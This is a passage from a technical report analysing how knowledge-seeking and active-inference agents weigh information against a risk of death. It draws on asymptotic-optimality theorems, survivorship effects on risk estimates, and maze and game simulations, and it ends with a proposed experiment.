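The kind of information matters even when C is fully uniform. Sajid and colleagues analyze information about hidden states, but say the same principles apply to learning the environment's rules. If survival is part of the hidden state and the agent counts it only once, an agent with uniform preferences treats Russian roulette with known odds as the Shannon-KSA does. It plays if it expects to gain less than 2.70 nats from the rest of its life, whereas the KL-KSA declines whenever K is above zero.

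The match with the Shannon-KSA arises because information about the state equals the entropy of the percept when each percept fully reveals the state. To obtain the KL-KSA instead, a designer must also remove the information about states, which Da Costa and colleagues call salience, and keep only the information about parameters, which they call novelty.

Sajid and colleagues illustrate their argument with a T-shaped maze like the earlier ones, in which the agent can move twice. The log preferences are 6 for finding cheese, −6 for choosing the wrong arm and 0 otherwise. Over 50 trials, the agent that minimises G goes to the cue and then to the arm with the cheese. The agent that seeks only information goes to the cue and then stays there or returns to the centre.

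This agent's staying out of the upper arms is little evidence of how it would treat a lethal gamble. After seeing the cue, it knows where the cheese is and has nothing left to learn anywhere in the maze, so the formula for information gain gives no penalty for entering an arm and getting stuck there. A test of its caution would need to leave something to learn outside the arms, which the agent would miss if it got stuck.

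The maze's preferences allow a rough comparison with the lever. If −6 represented death and zero represented ordinary life, Λ would be 6 nats. An agent that minimised G one step ahead would then accept up to an 11.6% chance of death in exchange for one bit of information. The maze never includes this choice.

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue more broadly that AIXI, the reward-seeking agent from which the knowledge-seeking agents derive, chooses actions by a rule mathematically equivalent to minimising expected variational free energy. They first turn AIXI's expected rewards into action probabilities, so that the action with the highest expected reward is the most probable. They then study Self-AIXI, a version that learns to predict its own behaviour instead of searching through every possible plan.

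Their free energy contains a term for how much the agent's actions determine its future. The maximum of this quantity is called empowerment. An agent with five moves that lead to five distinguishable places has an empowerment of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, for its next move, and a dead agent has none. A chance p of death at the lever therefore lowers expected empowerment for that move by 1.61p nats. Information about which environment the agent is in, such as whether A or B is true, adds no empowerment, because the agent's actions don't determine the answer. An agent that valued only empowerment would refuse the lever at any p above zero.

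Hayashi and Takahashi treat keeping options open as part of the same drive as reducing uncertainty, but at the lever an agent can reduce its uncertainty only by risking all its options. They also argue that Self-AIXI maximises empowerment as its policy approaches the optimal one. This argument seems to show only that an approximation to empowerment becomes accurate, not that the true empowerment becomes large. It therefore doesn't establish that the agent would avoid death to keep its options open.

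AIXI also has no preference distribution from which to calculate Λ, and it places no separate value on knowledge. If its rewards were positive while it was alive and zero after it died, it would risk its life at the lever only if knowing the answer could help it earn more reward.

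## What theorems say about a lifetime of exploration

The lever involves a single decision, but over a long life an agent may face the same danger many times, and a small chance of death each time can add up to near certainty. The main long-run theorem shows that a reward-seeking agent with a strong enough guarantee of learning to act well will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. Conversely, another argument shows that an agent that cares only about survival can stop exploring too early. Neither result directly covers the KL-KSA or an agent that minimises expected free energy (G), but parts of the reasoning apply to both agents.

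### Optimal in the end

The guarantee in question is asymptotic optimality. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines it, an agent with policy π has this property in a class of environments if, in every one of them, its value converges to the best possible value:

V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

Here h is the history so far, and value means expected discounted future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to tend to zero with probability 1, while weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of the gap's average over all steps so far. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) illustrates the difference with two actions, one of which pays off two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the better action must tend to 1, whereas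 a weakly optimal agent only has to choose it on a proportion of steps that tends to 1.

Neither version penalizes past mistakes, because both compare the agent with the best policy from its present position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, point out that an agent that kills itself at the first step, and then receives zero reward whatever it does, counts as asymptotically optimal. A stricter standard would compare the agent with what was possible from the start, but no agent can meet that standard in every environment. Suppose that in one environment, one first action leads to maximal reward forever and another to zero reward forever, and that a second environment swaps the two. Whichever action the agent chooses, it will receive zero reward forever in one of the environments.

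The standard is also demanding because it must hold in every computable environment, including those that change. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a family of environments in which a path to a high reward opens at some unknown step, and the agent has to take an unrewarding action several times in a row to find out whether the path is open. An agent that stopped checking after step 1,000 would miss a path that opened at step 1,001. To meet the standard, an agent therefore has to keep exploring forever, in stretches long enough to cover most of the future that matters under its discounting.

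### Why such an agent tries everything

The theorem in "Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat" relies on the No Heaven Assumption, under which the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, meaning that the agent never comes close to maximal rewards for the rest of its life. Cohen and colleagues use this assumption to prove a "Try Everything" lemma, which the lever can illustrate.

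Suppose an agent keeps getting chances to pull a lever but pulls it exactly five times. Imagine a second environment that matches the true one until the sixth pull, after which every reward is maximal forever. This environment is computable, so the guarantee has to hold there too. The agent never makes the sixth pull, so both environments give it the same percepts with the same probabilities, and it behaves identically in both. In the second environment, a sixth pull would have a value of 1 at every opportunity. By the No Heaven Assumption, the agent's actual value stays below 1 by some margin, so the gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of pulls.

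The full lemma applies to any computable way of acting, for any number of steps, from any situation that recurs infinitely often and that an algorithm can recognise. With probability 1, a strongly optimal agent will act in that way from that situation infinitely often, even if it thinks heaven is unlikely. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he thought it improbable and never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to jump.

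An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to a recognisable situation from which some computable way of acting, over a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with probability at least δ, where δ is fixed. By the lemma, the agent acts this way infinitely often. The probability that the event has still not happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − δ)^n, which tends to zero as n grows. For example, if each pull carries a 1% chance of death, an agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 pulls and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

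Every conceivable event therefore either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a huge amount of capacity to become unable to destroy itself, and note that even a pen gives a person the means to do so. The theorem does not depend on a particular definition of death, which could mean zero reward forever or percepts that no longer depend on the agent's actions. But the theorem's environments always return a percept, so death has to show up in the history and cannot be the end of all percepts. A second theorem gives a similar result for weakly optimal agents, but only for situations that make up a lasting proportion of the agent's steps.

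An original calculation shows that repeated attempts need not make death certain if the chance of death per attempt shrinks towards zero. If the first pull of the lever kills with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/16 and so on, the agent can pull it infinitely often and have a 50% chance of living forever. The theorem would classify this death as inaccessible, although every pull carried a risk of death.

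Second, the theorem doesn't specify when death occurs, and an agent that is certain to die eventually can still live for a very long time. Suppose that at each step t, an agent has a 1/t probability of pulling a lever that carries a 1% chance of death. The agent will almost surely die eventually, but it has an 87% chance of being alive after a million steps, and that chance falls to 50% only after about 10^30 steps. This schedule would not explore enough for every environment, however, because the agent would almost never take several exploratory actions in a row.

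### Which agents the theorem covers

Cohen and colleagues apply their result to three agents known to be asymptotically optimal, and report that all three satisfy the lemma even without the No Heaven Assumption. The first uses Thompson sampling. It draws an environment at random from its beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. The second is BayesExp, the agent described earlier that seeks information whenever it expects to gain more than a falling threshold.

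The third is Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which the 2019 paper introduced. Inq usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but sometimes follows an "expedition", a plan of m steps that maximises expected information gain. Its probability of taking the next action of a given expedition is

min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain}

where η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities of all expeditions from adding up to more than 1. Inq considers expeditions of every length, including those it could have begun a few steps ago, and has to choose afresh at each step whether to continue.

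Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal as long as it does not become ever more farsighted. The proof requires a prior with finite entropy, so they penalise complex environments slightly more than the usual universal prior does. Inq can then gain only a finite amount of information, and its probability of exploring tends to zero. It still explores infinitely often, just as an event with probability 1/t at each step t keeps happening forever.

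Inq and the KL-KSA measure information in the same way but can treat a danger very differently. Suppose that η is 1 and our usual lever, worth 0.693 nats, is the most informative single action available. Inq's one-step expedition is then to pull the lever, with a probability capped at 1/2. By this original calculation, Inq pulls the lever with a probability of at least 50% at the first step, even if doing so is certain to kill it, because a one-step expedition takes no account of what Inq could learn later. The KL-KSA with 2 nats of remaining information (K) refuses the lever if the chance of death is above 35%.

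The theorem does not by itself cover the KL-KSA, which seeks no reward and judges danger by its own beliefs. However, a similar argument, original to this report, suggests that some versions of the agent would also try everything. Suppose that a KL-KSA discounts the future by a fixed factor per step and has a finite-entropy prior that includes every computable environment. Under some hypothesis, the next pull of the lever will always produce something new, and the agent cannot rule this out without pulling. If it refused the lever forever, the information it expects from a pull would therefore stay above some fixed amount. But the total information is finite, so the amount it expects to learn from all sources must tend to zero. The agent therefore cannot refuse the lever forever.

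For example, an agent that gives such a hypothesis a weight of 0.001 expects to gain 0.0079 nats by testing it. If a pull has a 1% chance of killing the agent, then under the now-or-never rule it pulls once K is below 0.79 nats. The 2013 result that the KL-KSA avoids traps does not rule this out, because an agent with such a broad prior is never quite certain that something is a trap. Discounting also matters, because an undiscounted agent whose horizon moves forward with it can put off pulling the lever forever.

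An agent that minimises expected free energy has no guarantee of becoming optimal, so the theorem does not cover it either. If it looks one step ahead and gives death a preferred probability of 0.001, the same 1% chance of death raises its expected free energy (G) by 0.069 nats, far more than the 0.0079 nats that information gain takes off. Its survival log-odds (Λ) do not shrink as it learns, so it can refuse the lever forever, provided it always takes the policy with the lowest G. If it instead draws policies with probability proportional to exp(−G), it pulls the lever on about 48% of steps and has an even chance of being dead within about 143 steps. Its random choices eventually kill it, whether or not it has anything left to learn.

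Cohen and colleagues respond to their theorem with a different agent, Mentee, which never explores on its own. The more it expects to learn from handing control to a mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that Mentee's probability of deferring tends to zero and that, in the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor. Expected information determines only when Mentee explores, and the mentor chooses the actions, so its exploration is as safe as the mentor's behaviour. Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalised wrongly from what it had seen.

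### Agents that stop exploring

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, the reward-seeking agent described earlier, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues illustrate why with a simplified Bayesian agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to its always giving 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, its credence that the action will always give 0 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent has no reason to explore again.

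Orseau calls this the good enough effect. The agent decides its current strategy is good enough and stops exploring, so it never discovers later changes in the environment that only exploration would reveal. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that continue.

Ring and Orseau describe a more extreme case, a survival agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. Its utility is 1 at each step when its code is intact and 0 otherwise. The agent still has some reason to explore, because understanding its environment helps it avoid danger. But in Statement 5, they argue that in some environments it will stop exploring. In their example, action 1 is harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never tries action 0 again. If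 action 0 later became harmless, or even useful for survival, the agent would not find out.

Sharp survival preferences can have a similar effect on an agent that minimises expected free energy, though this is only an analogy, because the survival agent places no value on information for its own sake. Suppose an agent believes that an action has a 1% chance of being fatal and is otherwise harmless, and that trying it would settle the question. By an original calculation, the expected information gain from trying it is 0.056 nats. If C(dead) is 0.001 and the agent looks one step ahead, the expected penalty for the risk of death is 0.069 nats, so the agent refuses. Its other actions won't change its credence, so it will avoid the action forever, even if the action is harmless. It would try the action only if its credence that the action is fatal were below about 0.27%.

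As in the poison test, the KL-KSA would take this risk once its K fell below 5.6 nats. It would therefore be more likely than the other agent to discover that an action it wrongly feared is safe, but also more likely to die if the action is dangerous. Setting C(dead) to zero could leave the other agent unable to choose any action, because an agent that considers every computable environment gives every action some chance of being fatal.

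### Why survivors underestimate danger

In most of the gambles so far, the agent knows the chance of death p. In practice it would have to estimate p from experience, and it can only learn from dangers it has survived. Martin, Everitt and Hutter analyse this problem in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where the probabilities of the percepts can sum to less than 1 and the shortfall represents the chance of death. They compare a risky environment with its safe counterpart, which rescales these probabilities so that they sum to 1. Every percept is therefore at least as probable in the safe counterpart as in the risky environment.

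Theorem 10 follows directly. Relative to its credence in the safe counterpart, the agent's credence in the true, risky environment can never rise, and it falls whenever the agent survives a risk. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent learns nothing after it dies. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

Theorem 11 states that, for an agent with Solomonoff's prior in a computable risky environment, the estimated chance of death on the path it actually follows tends to zero, whatever the true chance. The total expected squared difference between the agent's forecasts and those of the safe counterpart is finite, so the difference must tend to zero. An agent that ran a fixed risk at every step would almost surely die before getting near this limit. Theorem 10 matters more for such an agent because it applies from the first danger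 the agent survives.

The estimate can remain high for actions that the agent does not take. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that "it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". In the paper's example, one action is always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, is certain death. An agent that never jumps receives the same percepts as it would in an environment where jumping is safe, so it never becomes more confident that jumping is safe.

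Both theorems concern beliefs and hold for any sequence of actions, so they do not depend on what the agent values. They should therefore apply to a KL-KSA with the same prior. They should also apply to an agent that minimises expected free energy if its model has it learn p, though a designer can instead fix p by hand. If such an agent estimates p by counting, starting with one count for death and 19 for survival, its estimate falls from 5% to 1% after 80 survived pulls, whether the true chance of death is one in a million or one in ten.

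An underestimate of this kind can change whether an agent pulls the lever. In this original example, a lever either has a 15% chance of killing the agent at every pull or is harmless, and each pull answers a new yes-or-no question. A one-step agent that minimises G with C(dead) at 0.001 accepts a chance of death up to 10%, as does a KL-KSA with a K of 7 nats. Either agent would refuse to pull if it knew the chance of death was 15%. But if it considers the two possibilities equally likely, it estimates the chance at 7.5% and pulls. After surviving ten pulls, it lowers its estimate to 2.5% and becomes more willing to pull for less informative answers.

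This agent has reasoned well, because it assigns a 16% chance to having the lethal lever and, under its prior, 16% of the agents that survive ten pulls do have it. But if its lever is lethal, it had only a 20% chance of surviving those ten pulls, and its next pull is as dangerous as the first.

Now suppose the agent starts with a credence of 90% that the lever is lethal. Its estimate of p is 13.5%, so it refuses, and the estimate stays at 13.5% because only pulling the lever could change it. The agent that minimises G keeps refusing as long as its preferences stay the same, even if the lever is harmless. The KL-KSA also refuses at first, but its K falls as it uses up its safe sources of information, and it becomes willing to pull once K reaches about 5 nats. From then on, each pull it survives lowers its estimate of p while K continues to shrink, and both changes reduce its expected loss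 from the next pull.

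## What simulated agents have done near danger

Simulations can partly check the thresholds calculated in the earlier sections. Researchers have put agents that minimise expected free energy (G) among holes and electric shocks, and have let knowledge-seeking agents explore mazes. In most of these experiments, a mishap only ends the episode or gives the agent an unpleasant percept, and the agent keeps what it has learned, so the details of each environment matter as much as the scores.

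### Falling through the ice

Sajid and colleagues adapted FrozenLake, a standard test environment for reinforcement learning, into a 3×3 grid of ice. The agent starts in one corner. One of two squares has a frisbee and the other has a hole. The agent knows which two squares these are, but not which one has the hole. An episode ends when the agent enters either square, or after 15 steps. The agent then returns to the start and keeps its beliefs.

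The prior preferences (C) gave the frisbee 4 nats and the hole −4, making the frisbee about 3,000 times as likely as the hole. Over 200 simulations of 500 episodes each, an agent with these preferences reached the frisbee in 99.88% of episodes. An agent with no preferences reached it in 50.03% and otherwise fell into the hole. Sajid and colleagues explain that both squares give the second agent the same information, since finding the hole also reveals where the frisbee is. Once it had found either square, it had little left to learn, and it kept falling into the hole about half the time.

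In another version, the frisbee and the hole swapped places five times, and the agent with preferences still succeeded in 98.90% of episodes. It apparently learned where the hole was by falling into it. Without prior knowledge, such an agent should pick the wrong square in half of all first episodes and fall in once after each swap. By this report's own calculation, it should fail an average of 0.5 times in 500 episodes without swaps and 5.5 times with them, for success rates of 99.90% and 98.90%.

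An agent that dies permanently cannot learn this way. If every fall had permanently killed the agent, half of the agents with preferences would have died in the first episode, and the rest at the first swap, in episode 21.

Another experiment in the same paper more closely resembles the lever case. The researchers removed the preference for the frisbee, so the hole was the only outcome that mattered. Its log preference was ln 5, or 1.61 nats, below the others. Entering either square would reveal where the hole was but bring no other benefit, and it carried a 50% risk of falling in. Across 100 agents and 100 episodes each, the agents stayed out of both squares until time ran out. The one-step rule from the earlier sections predicts the same choice, because a 50% risk carries a penalty of 0.80 nats and learning the hole's location is worth only 0.693 nats.

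The margin is small. By the same rule, the agent would have entered if it had disliked the hole by less than ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Agents with no preferences did enter the squares in this experiment, and they reached the frisbee in 44% of episodes. Sajid and colleagues did not try values between zero and ln 5, so the experiment does not show how strong the dislike must be to keep the agent out. Staying out also doesn't prove that the agent weighed information against danger, since two reinforcement learning agents given the equivalent reward stayed out too.

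When the agent had a preference for the frisbee, adding an aversion to the hole made almost no difference. Over 100 episodes, it succeeded 99.52% of the time with the aversion and 99.50% without it. Both figures match one blind guess in the first episode. The agent took this 50% gamble in either case because the chance of finding the frisbee offset the risk of the hole.

Sajid and colleagues also let agents learn their preferences by counting the outcomes they experienced. An agent can't leave the hole within an episode, so one that fell in early kept observing itself there, and its count for that outcome grew. Some agents came to prefer holes and others frisbees, depending on which they met first. In one set of runs, an agent that both explored and learned its preferences went straight to the hole after five trials. If the agent starts with one count per outcome and each fall adds one, five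 falls make the hole six times as likely as the frisbee under C, a preference of 1.79 nats.

Sajid and colleagues consider a hole-seeking agent a success because it behaves consistently over time. That judgement depends on resetting the agent after each death, which allows it to learn to prefer dying. The agent in the earlier example, which learned C by counting its steps of life, became more careful as it aged because it had never recorded a death.

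### Planning around what the agent will learn

Many active-inference agents choose among fixed sequences of actions, such as "go to the cue, then turn left". A contingent plan makes the second action depend on what the agent observes after the first, as in "go to the cue, then turn whichever way it indicates". An agent that considers only fixed sequences can still choose a new one after each observation, but it doesn't take this into account when deciding whether to seek the observation.

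*Sophisticated Inference* lets an agent's plan depend on what it observes by searching a tree of possible futures. For each available action, the agent lists the outcomes it might observe, works out what it would believe after each one, and scores the actions it would take with those beliefs. It averages these scores back to the first action, weighting each branch by its probability.

The paper tests this method on a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze like the earlier ones. The log preferences are 2 nats for the reward and −2 for the punishment, and the cue is 95% reliable. The rat makes two moves per trial for 32 trials, and after the first couple of trials the reward is always on the left. A rat that planned both moves visited the cue until trial 16 and then began going directly to the reward. A rat that looked only one move ahead behaved similarly but switched at trial 10.

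When the cue itself carried a penalty of one nat, the contingent planner still visited it, and switched to the reward at trial 12. The other rat stayed in the centre throughout, so it avoided every punishment but never found the reward or learned anything about the maze.

A short calculation, not in the paper, explains the difference. The cue provides 0.49 nats of information, less than the one-nat penalty for visiting it, so a rat that considers only its next move prefers the centre. But after seeing the cue, the rat can choose an arm that is 95% likely to hold the reward, which is worth 1.8 nats on average. Visiting the cue and following it is therefore about 1.3 nats better than staying in the centre for both moves.

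The same foresight can make an agent accept a greater risk of death. In the earlier example, the lever reveals which of two wells is poisoned, and the agent must drink from one of them at the next step. If C(dead) is 0.001, an original calculation shows that the highest p the agent accepts is about 6% when it considers only fixed sequences of actions, and 25% when it plans contingently. The contingent planner accepts more risk at the lever because knowing which well is poisoned will let it avoid a 50% risk at the wells. But contingent planning discourages pointless risks such as Russian roulette, because the agent counts the news of its survival only once.

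To save time, the tree search in *Sophisticated Inference* stops following branches whose probability is below 1/16 (6.25%), which could be hazardous where actions can kill. If the planner counts the first step of being dead and then drops the branch, a chance of death below 6.25% would carry a penalty for only one step, however long death lasted. With ten steps and C(dead) at 0.001, the agent would then pull the original lever at any p below 6.25%, instead of only below about 1%.

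Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, show that contingent planning does not require a tree search. They add the value of information to the agent's model as extra factors, called epistemic priors, and then infer future states and actions together. The resulting beliefs can include a different action for each state the agent might reach. Forcing future actions to be independent of future states prevents contingent planning, even though the value of information remains in the model.

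Their test environment, the Reactivity Maze, has a ring of five locations. One of two locations on the ring is the goal, and a cue reveals which. After visiting the cue, the agent resumes from a random location on the ring, so it can't know in advance which move will lead to the goal. A knob controls how reliably the agent moves. When the knob is turned down, moving around the ring often sends the agent into a sink it can never leave. Reaching the goal with the knob fully up gives a reward of 1, the wrong location gives −1, and the sink gives 0.33.

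Each method had 100 episodes of up to five steps, and planned three steps ahead.

| Method | Values information | Plans contingently | Visited the cue | Reached the goal | Ended in the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | no | yes | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Preferences, corrected for uncontrollable noise | no | yes | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| Epistemic priors | yes | yes | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Epistemic priors, actions independent of states | yes | no | 100% | 1% | 43% |
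| Standard expected free energy | yes | no | 55% | 12% | 46% |
| Sophisticated Inference | yes | yes | 100% | 95% | 0% |

Only the two methods that both valued information and let planned actions depend on future states reached the goal reliably. The agent whose planned actions could not depend on future states visited the cue in all 100 episodes but reached the goal in only one. In a lethal gamble, a similar agent might risk its life for information that its plans could not use.

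The sink in the Reactivity Maze resembles death only in being inescapable. It is a refuge with a guaranteed positive reward, so agents that chose it were being cautious. Visiting the cue was also safe, because that move always succeeded. The move had a slightly lower prior probability, a penalty of about 0.1 nats, compared with one nat in the T-shaped maze. To make the maze a lethal gamble, a researcher would have to make the sink the worst outcome and add some chance that the trip to the cue ends there.

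### A curious rat and mild shocks

*Sophisticated Inference* also reports an experiment in which a simulated rat risks repeated mild shocks to explore an 8×8 maze. Any tile may give a shock, and the rat does not know which tiles are safe. It prefers a safe tile to a shock by 2 nats and has no preference about where it goes. In 64 moves it visited nearly every tile. A rat that placed no value on information returned to its first tile, which it knew to be safe, and stayed there.

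This result seems to show that curiosity can overcome a moderate aversion, but the way the paper measures information may account for it. For each outcome on a tile, the information bonus is

½(1/a − 1/a₀)

where a is the rat's count for that outcome and a₀ is its total count for the tile. The simulation started each count at 1/64. For an unvisited tile with two possible outcomes, the formula gives ½(64 − 32) = 16 nats. But an observation with two possible values cannot provide more than 0.693 nats. An exact original calculation gives 0.67 nats for these starting counts.

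The difference is large enough to change the rat's behaviour. An unvisited tile has a predicted 50% chance of a shock, so moving there carries an average penalty of 1 nat relative to staying on a safe tile. With the exact value of 0.67 nats, a rat that looked one step ahead would stay put. With a bonus of 16 nats, it would explore even if the shocks were fatal and C(dead) were one in a million, since a 50% chance of death would then carry a one-step penalty of 6.9 nats. After one safe visit, the bonus for the same tile falls to about 0.5 nats, which helps explain why the rat avoided tiles it had already explored.

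An experiment on lethal gambles would therefore need to calculate information exactly. Otherwise, a small change in the starting counts could matter more than the preference for survival.

### Knowledge-seekers in a maze without traps

Aslanides tested the KL-KSA, the Shannon-KSA and the Square-KSA in a 10×10 maze. One tile dispensed a reward 75% of the time an agent was on it. Each agent had 50 runs of 200 steps, and its score was the percentage of reachable tiles it visited. In some runs, the agent knew the layout of the maze and only had to find the dispenser. In others, it had to learn what was on every tile.

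When the layout was unknown, the KL-KSA visited 98.8% of the reachable tiles on average, compared with 86.9% for the Square-KSA and 72.7% for the Shannon-KSA. When the layout was known, the averages were 77.2%, 66.2% and 65.9% respectively. Aslanides also placed a source of random percepts beside the starting tile. The Shannon-KSA and the Square-KSA stayed there observing it, while the KL-KSA explored normally.

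The KL-KSA scored lower with a known layout because once it found the dispenser, it knew everything about the maze. Its remaining information (K) was then zero, and so was the value of every action. The software breaks ties at random, so the agent wandered aimlessly for the rest of the run. Nothing in the maze could hurt it, but an agent like this would have no reason to avoid a danger. If it stayed beside a known trap until it walked in, with five equally likely actions at each step, it would have an 89% chance of walking in within ten steps.

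The software includes trap tiles, which an agent cannot leave and cannot tell from empty tiles without stepping on them. But Aslanides mentions no trap in describing these experiments, and the published account by Aslanides and colleagues lists only empty tiles, walls and dispensers. The scores, which averaged 98.8% with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, also make a reachable trap unlikely, because an agent that did not know the layout could have stepped into one and ended its exploration.

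Adding a trap to the maze would not be enough to test the KL-KSA's caution. When the layout is unknown, the agent initially considers all four tile types, but once it sees that a neighbouring tile is not a wall, it treats the tile as either empty or a dispenser. It gives a trap zero probability, so it could not weigh the risk before stepping in. When the layout is known, the agent knows where the traps are, so entering one would not be an informative gamble.

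The planner also looks only six steps ahead, so it leaves out most of what the agent would lose by dying. Suppose the dispenser could be on any of 50 tiles. The agent's uncertainty is then 3.91 nats, but by an original calculation it expects to gain only about 0.40 nats from checking the next six tiles. If offered the lever, which is worth 0.693 nats, it would pull it even if death were certain. An agent that looked far enough ahead to count all 3.91 nats would refuse to pull the lever if the chance of death were above 18%.

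The planner could miss rare dangers because it estimates the value of an action by simulating 600 possible futures. Even if all 600 began with the same lever, and that lever had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the agent, about 55% of such searches would include no deaths. The agent would then act as if the lever were safe.

In the 2013 paper that introduced the KL-KSA, Orseau and colleagues also describe toy experiments in which the agent behaved as expected. In the abstract, they list the avoidance of inescapable traps as a separate result and do not say whether any of the experiments contained a trap.

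### Games that restart and agents that starve

Curiosity-driven agents in video games seem both to avoid death and to seek out danger. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for reaching situations they predicted poorly. The agents received no signal that a game had ended, so death only returned them to the opening scene. They learned to avoid dying, apparently because they had seen the opening scene many times and could already predict it.

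*Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, published the same year by Burda, Edwards and two colleagues, describes less cautious behaviour. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that also received the game's own rewards collected the ones it could get reliably, then jumped back and forth over a moving skull and moved in and out of laser gates. The researchers suggest that such situations stay novel because the agent seldom experiences them.

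These agents value prediction error rather than information gain, so at best they loosely resemble the two agents compared here. They also lose much less from a restart than they would from destruction. If an agent needs 100 steps to get back to where it died and has 10,000 steps left, a restart uses up about 1% of its remaining time to explore, while permanent death would take all of it. The games therefore offer little evidence about how such agents would behave if they had only one life.

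Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues study agents that seek variety in their future actions and states. Death is more final for these agents, which must find food and can never act again if they run out of energy. The researchers compare them with agents that minimise expected free energy. Kiefer's objection that real death is not a state of zero entropy applies to this model. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's 2026 comparison extends this work to agents that are uncertain about their state.

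Starvation is a different problem from the lever. An agent that needs food may have to explore to live, so curiosity and survival often favour the same action. In a lethal gamble, the agent can live safely without the answer, and its only reason to take the risk is to learn it. The starvation studies also do not appear to include a knowledge-seeking agent.

### One lever, two agents

A direct test would give both agents the same lever in the same small world. The following design is original to this report. The world contains up to ten safe boxes, each of which answers a different yes-or-no question and takes one step to open. At some unexpected step, the agent gets a single chance to pull the lever, which reveals whether A or B is true and kills the agent with known probability p. After death, the agent receives the same percept for the remaining steps, and the next run begins with a new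 agent that remembers nothing.

The two agents should have the same hypotheses, prior beliefs and number of steps, and differ only in how they score a plan. Both should plan contingently and evaluate every branch, however unlikely. This is feasible because each of the eleven questions is unanswered, answered yes or answered no, so a living agent has at most 177,147 combinations to consider.

The experimenter would then vary three quantities:

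- **The chance of death (p)** would range from 0.1% to 100%.
- **The remaining information (K)** would depend on the number of unopened boxes. With 0, 1, 3 or 10 boxes and enough time to open them, K is 0, 0.69, 2.08 or 6.93 nats.
- **The survival log-odds (Λ)** would depend on C(dead). Values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.001 and one in a million give a Λ of 0, 2.20, 6.91 and 13.8 nats.

The thresholds calculated earlier predict that, for a given p, the KL-KSA's choice depends on K but not Λ, while the other agent's choice depends mainly on Λ unless Λ is small.

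Several control conditions would help explain the choices. A safe lever would test whether each agent seeks the answer. A lethal lever that displays only random noise would test whether the information is what attracts the agent. A lever that gives its answer only if the agent survives would show how much of the risk the agent accepts for knowledge it can never use. The experimenter should also run two versions of the agent that minimises G, one that counts survival as state information and one that doesn't, because this choice can change the predicted limit severalfold.

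One run per setting is enough to show whether an agent pulls the lever if it always takes its best-scoring plan, but many more are needed if it chooses plans with probability proportional to exp(−G). Even after 100 runs with no pulls, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of pulling extends to about 4%, which would be a serious risk for an agent that met the lever every day.

A later version could hide p and let the agent estimate it from repeated pulls. The surviving agents would tend to underestimate the danger, so the analysis would have to include every agent that started.
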